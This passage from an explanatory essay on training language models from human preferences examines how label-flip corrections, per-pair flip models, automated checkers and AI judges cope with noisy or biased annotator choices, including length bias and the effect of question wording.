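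Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on film reviews and Anthropic's dialogue data, and found that it withstood noisy labels better than direct preference optimisation and its conservative version. They added the noise themselves by flipping labels at random, the same kind of error that the formula assumes.

A real project has to estimate $e$. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation, but the held-out labels contain the same noise. The repeated pairs in an audit give a more direct estimate, but it may not be precise enough. In the example, using 17%, the bottom of the audit's range, would give a fitted gap of 1.85, while using 24%, the top, would give 3.22. At 26% or above, the corrected loss would have no minimum.

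A more basic difficulty is that repeats measure all wavering, including wavering that comes from a weak preference. An annotator who picks A 73% of the time will match their own earlier choice 61% of the time, which gives an apparent flip rate of 27%. If the developer plugs 27% into the formula, the 73% becomes 100% and the gap becomes infinite. That is correct if the annotator always prefers A and sometimes slips, but badly wrong if they prefer A only mildly. The repeats fit both explanations equally well, so the developer has to decide which one to assume before correcting for the wavering.

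### When the flip rate depends on the pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* drops the assumption that every pair has the same flip rate. It adds a small model that estimates a flip probability $\varepsilon$ for each pair from the lengths of the answers, how predictable their text is to the language model, and the score gap between them. If $p$ is the probability of the recorded choice without flips, the loss is

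$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)\big]$$

Training alternates between the flip model and the language model. A label has almost no effect when the flip probability for its pair is near 50%, and training treats it as reversed when the probability is above 50%.

This should help if people make more mistakes on long or closely matched answers, as they probably do. But the method also gives less weight to labels that the model rates as unlikely. If the model gives a recorded choice a 10% chance and the estimated flip probability is 20%, the label updates the scores with a weight of 0.21, compared with 0.90 in ordinary training and 1.23 with the loss of Chowdhury and colleagues. When the model is right, the low weight protects it from a wrong label. But if the model has already learned to favour long answers, the method will discount many correct labels that favour short ones.

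With one label per pair, the data also can't distinguish a high flip rate from a weak preference. A 62% share for A could mean that 62% prefer it and no labels flip, or that 70% prefer it and 20% of labels flip. The method chooses between these explanations using its assumed formulas, which an audit could check by repeating pairs.

Neither this loss nor the one with a uniform flip rate can remove an influence that pushes everyone the same way. Suppose 62% of people would choose the longer of two answers on its merits, but its length raises that share to 82%. Random flips can only move the 62% towards 38%, the share who would choose the shorter answer, so no flip rate, whether for this pair or for all pairs, can produce 82%. The features in *When Human Preferences Flip* include the size of the difference in length but not which answer is longer, so they can represent confusion but not a bias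 towards longer answers.

The effect of question wording is even harder to correct after the labels are collected. If every annotator read the same question, its wording influenced every label, and the data can't be used to separate that influence from what people want. Before collecting labels, a project needs to assign two wordings at random so that it can later fit a term for each and see which preferences hold under both. To measure the effect of length, it also needs to include pairs of responses that differ in length but contain the same information.

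### Using tests or AI judges instead

Some training uses no annotators. Lambert describes building preference pairs automatically in mathematics, with a correct answer as the chosen one and an incorrect answer as the rejected one. The same method works for instructions that a program can check. In his example, the model is asked for a short poem about a goldfish, with the instruction that every sentence start with the letter g. The developer has a model write one poem with the instruction and another without it, and labels the first as the chosen answer.

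A checker of this kind gives the same result every time, so preference stability isn't an issue, but it covers only part of what makes a response good. A program that checks a poem for the letter g doesn't assess the poem's quality, and a solution that passes a correctness check may still be confusing to read. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that such rewards could make preference data less important, but point out that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still depend heavily on human judgements.

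AI feedback can be used more widely, because a language model can compare any two answers. According to Lambert, many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback or an existing reward model, since good human data is slow and expensive to collect. He says nobody outside the leading companies knows the balance between human and AI labels used to train the latest models. Professional annotators still produce datasets for the most popular models.

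An AI judge can be consistent and still be wrong, so its consistency is weak evidence of its accuracy. Developers usually validate judges by measuring how often they agree with people, so unstable human labels affect the validation too. With a flip rate of 20%, a judge that matched more than 80% of human labels would have learned some of the errors. A judge that shared the annotators' bias toward long answers could also appear more accurate than one that didn't.

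Many projects will probably mix these sources. In the headache example, a reference table can catch the unsafe dose, and an AI judge can check whether the answer tells the user when to see a doctor. Somebody still has to decide whether four brisk lines or three sympathetic paragraphs would serve a worried user better, even if they do so by writing instructions for the AI judge instead of labelling the pair.
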